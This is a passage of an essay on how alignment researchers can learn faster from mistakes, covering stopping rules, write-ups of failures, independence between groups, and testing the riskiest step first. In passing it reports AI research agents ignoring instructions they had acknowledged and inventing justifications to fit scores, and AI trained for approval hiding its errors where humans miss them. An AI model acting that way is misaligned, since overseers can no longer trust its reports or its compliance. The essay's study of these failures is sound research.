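Judging proposals quickly but unreliably doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 would work and reviewers judge each one correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would pass 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so only 1 in 12 of those that pass would work. Reviewing ten times as many proposals would give ten times as many successes, but there would still be 11 failures for each success. The ratio may even get worse because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, when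 developers train an AI to win human approval, its remaining errors are concentrated among those people are least likely to catch.

### Making mistakes easier to learn from

Researchers can do several things to get more out of each wrong idea, and most of them cost little.

The easiest step is to name the assumption that a proposal depends on. For example, Ngo wrote in his post that his main reason for optimism about ELK was that "Weight-sharing makes deception much harder", meaning roughly that an AI will find it harder to hide something if it uses the same internal parameters for many purposes. Three readers asked him for an explanation or a source, and one of them gave a reason to expect the opposite. If he had written only that he was optimistic about ELK, they would have had much less to question. Ngo himself spent a long time working through another researcher's posts before he realised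 which assumption he disagreed with.

Naming an assumption doesn't make it true, and early in a project a researcher may not know what she is assuming. But she can say so, as Ngo did when he labelled one of his series speculative brainstorming.

Researchers can also decide in advance what result would make them stop. This protects them from making one excuse after another for a favourite idea, as the biochemists did in their search for high-energy molecules. As a related safeguard, Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and didn't let it change the paper afterwards. This stopped the agents from inventing a justification to fit the score, though it didn't tell them when to give up.

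A good stopping rule should specify how strong the test must be as well as what result would count as failure. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 20% chance of being right, and her test has a 5% chance of favouring a wrong idea. If the test detects a right idea only 30% of the time, a negative result should lower her estimate from 20% to about 16%, and she has little reason to stop. If it detects a right idea 90% of the time, the estimate should fall below 3%. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents gave up on ideas after weak tests.

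It also helps if someone other than the researcher enforces the rule. The agents in that study acknowledged instructions to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but later ignored them.

Conceptual work may have no test, but a researcher can set a date by which she expects a specific result, or look for a proof that the approach can't work. One commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* argued that alignment researchers rarely consider the second option. Mathematicians spent centuries looking for a general formula that would solve fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots, until others proved that none exists. The commenter wanted at least a few people to look for a similar proof about alignment, and Shimi was open to the idea. A valid proof would save a lot of effort, but a flawed one could end a good line of research, so any such proof would need the same scrutiny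 as a proposed solution.

Writing up failures saves other people from repeating them, as the simulations of biomedical research showed. Chen and colleagues provide some further evidence from agents that normally posted every result, good or bad, on a shared forum. On one fault, the agents closed 23% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17% without it. Chen and colleagues tried each version only once, so the difference could be luck. The detector paper shows how a write-up can mislead. Other researchers could have used a report that six particular approaches failed on small tests, but a claim that no approach can work might discourage them from trying a seventh.

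Sharing everything could make researchers think alike, so some advice recommends keeping groups partly independent. Zollman's simulations supported this mainly for hard problems with little data, and the agents with reliable scores did well without much variety. Independence is more valuable when several groups judge whether an AI is safe. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 1 in 20.

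Bowkis and colleagues think using AI agents as researchers will make this worse, because agents with the same training will tend to make the same errors. Five copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for five research groups. Groups can share their data and failures and still be independent in the way that matters here if they use different methods and assumptions and reach their own conclusions before reading one another's.

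### Testing the riskiest step first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, recommends starting a project with the step most likely to fail. Suppose a project has two steps that each take a week, and both must succeed. One has a 90% chance of success and the other 30%. A researcher who starts with the safer step has a 90% chance of needing the second week, so she should expect to spend 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 weeks. If she starts with the riskier step, that chance drops to 30% and the expected time to 1.3 weeks.

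Her chance of success is 27% in either order. But if she works through many such projects, she will have one success every 4.8 weeks instead of every 7. The best argument for making mistakes faster is that she gets more successes per year by finding out sooner which projects won't work, without having to choose worse projects.

The advice depends on how long the steps take and whether the project needs all of them.

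| Project | Expected weeks, starting with the 30% step | Expected weeks, starting with the 90% step |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps must succeed; one week each | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Both steps must succeed; the 30% step takes ten weeks | 10.3 | 10 |
| Either step is enough; one week each | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the riskier step takes ten weeks, it is slightly better to spend a week on the easier one first. In general, she should divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes and start with the step that has the highest result. If she needs only one of the two steps to succeed, she should start with the one more likely to work, unless the other would be worth much more.

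The calculation also assumes that she can tell whether a step has failed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied always began with their most ambitious hypothesis. Because their tests were so weak, they rejected the best ideas first and settled for the weakest ones.

The advice would probably have helped with sparse autoencoders, where comparing them with linear probes was one of the riskiest steps. That step is easier to identify in hindsight, but a researcher who has named the assumption her project depends on already has a good candidate for the riskiest step.

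In his advice, Steinhardt uses "riskiest" to describe the step most likely to fail, which may not be the most dangerous one. If a step could do serious harm outside the laboratory, researchers should first try it on a small, isolated model, even if that delays the answer.
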